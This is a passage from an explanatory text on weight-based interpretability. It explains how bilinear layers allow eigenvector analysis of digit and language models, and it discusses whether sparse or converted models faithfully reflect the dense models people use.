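Weights are also hard to read because of the activation function. A rectifier switches a neuron on for some inputs and off for others, which is why multiplying the weights of successive layers can give the wrong picture. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use bilinear layers, which have no such switch. Each hidden neuron has two sets of incoming weights, w and v, and multiplies the two weighted sums. With two inputs, its activation is

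(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂) = w₁v₁x₁² + (w₁v₂ + w₂v₁)x₁x₂ + w₂v₂x₂²

The two products w₁v₂ and w₂v₁ affect the activation only through their sum, so one can divide the sum equally between two cells of a symmetric matrix Q:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | w₁v₁ | ½(w₁v₂ + w₂v₁) |
| x₂ | ½(w₁v₂ + w₂v₁) | w₂v₂ |

The activation is then xᵀQx. If an output adds up several hidden neurons with outgoing weights u, its matrix is the sum of their matrices, each multiplied by that neuron's weight. The hidden neurons no longer appear separately, so their order and scale don't affect the picture. Weights that always cancel each other out disappear too.

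A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e, which satisfy Qe = λe, like the directions that PCA finds. (Here λ is an eigenvalue, not the strength of a penalty.) The output is a sum of separate terms:

y = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

A single bilinear neuron can compute exclusive-or. If w and v are both (1, −1), Q has 1 in its two diagonal cells and −1 in the other two. Its eigenvectors are (0.71, −0.71), with an eigenvalue of 2, and (0.71, 0.71), with an eigenvalue of 0. The output is therefore 2(0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂)², or (x₁ − x₂)², which equals 1 when exactly one input is 1. The eigenvectors show that the output depends only on the difference between the inputs.

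In a digit network, an eigenvector has a value for every pixel, so it can be drawn as an image. Pearce and colleagues colour positive regions blue and negative ones red. The square in the formula makes an eigenvector respond strongly if a digit covers its blue region or its red region, but not if it covers both equally. For the digit 5, the two most important eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal stroke at the top in different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues count against a 5, for example when they detect an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

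The pictures also showed a fault in networks trained without added noise, where some eigenvectors concentrated on a few pixels near the edge of the image. To test whether the networks relied on such pixels, the researchers used the eigenvectors to design a faint pattern limited to edge pixels that are active in less than 1% of images. Adding this pattern to digits caused many more errors than adding a shuffled version, so the network was using those pixels. Training on noisy images made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

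Bilinear layers hurt performance much less than sparse weights do. In small language models trained on the same amount of text, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with a version that uses rectifiers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, a common modern design. With equal training time, the three losses were almost identical.

The weights of a large bilinear model are still not easy to read. Drawing eigenvectors requires a meaningful output, such as "5", and Pearce and colleagues had to use sparse autoencoders to find one deep inside a language model. Each extra layer also complicates the formula, because two bilinear layers in a row multiply inputs four at a time instead of two. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) combines bilinear layers with a bilinear form of attention to build whole transformers, and cites evidence that they perform about as well as standard ones. It notes that the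 table of weights for a whole deep network can be too large to construct, so researchers have to work with each layer's table separately.

### Is the readable network the one people use?

People mostly use dense models with ordinary layers, and a network trained to be readable may solve the same problem differently. If so, an accurate drawing of the readable network could mislead people about the networks they use.

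Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that their sparse models resemble dense ones. Tokens that are hard for one kind of model to predict are mostly hard for the other, and the match is about as close as between two dense models with different random starts. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. This second result is more informative because the researchers predicted the failure from a specific mechanism, but other mechanisms could fail on long lists too.

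The researchers therefore also tried to tie a sparse model to a particular dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at every layer. The training reduced both translation errors and the errors made when one model starts a calculation and the other finishes it. A researcher can then change one node in the sparse model, translate the change and apply it to the dense model.

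They tried this on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, they changed the node for the type of quotation mark from double to single, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second, they changed a node that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's prediction changed as expected, but less strongly. These edits show that the translated directions can influence the dense model, but not that it normally uses them, since an edit can also work by creating activations that never occur in practice, as in the example with cats and dogs.

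Researchers can convert an existing model to use bilinear layers instead of training a separate one. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, by gradually removing the activation function from its SwiGLU layers during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text without the change. The conversion makes the layers easier to analyse, but it could also change how the model computes its answers, even if the loss stays similar.

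Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse training to produce or fully explain the most capable models. They suggest either building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to learn which mechanisms are common, or training a bridged model only on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception.

Retraining may not always be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as the features of sparse autoencoders, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. A small circuit can be drawn, but each neuron in it still has its full set of weights and may do something different on other prompts.
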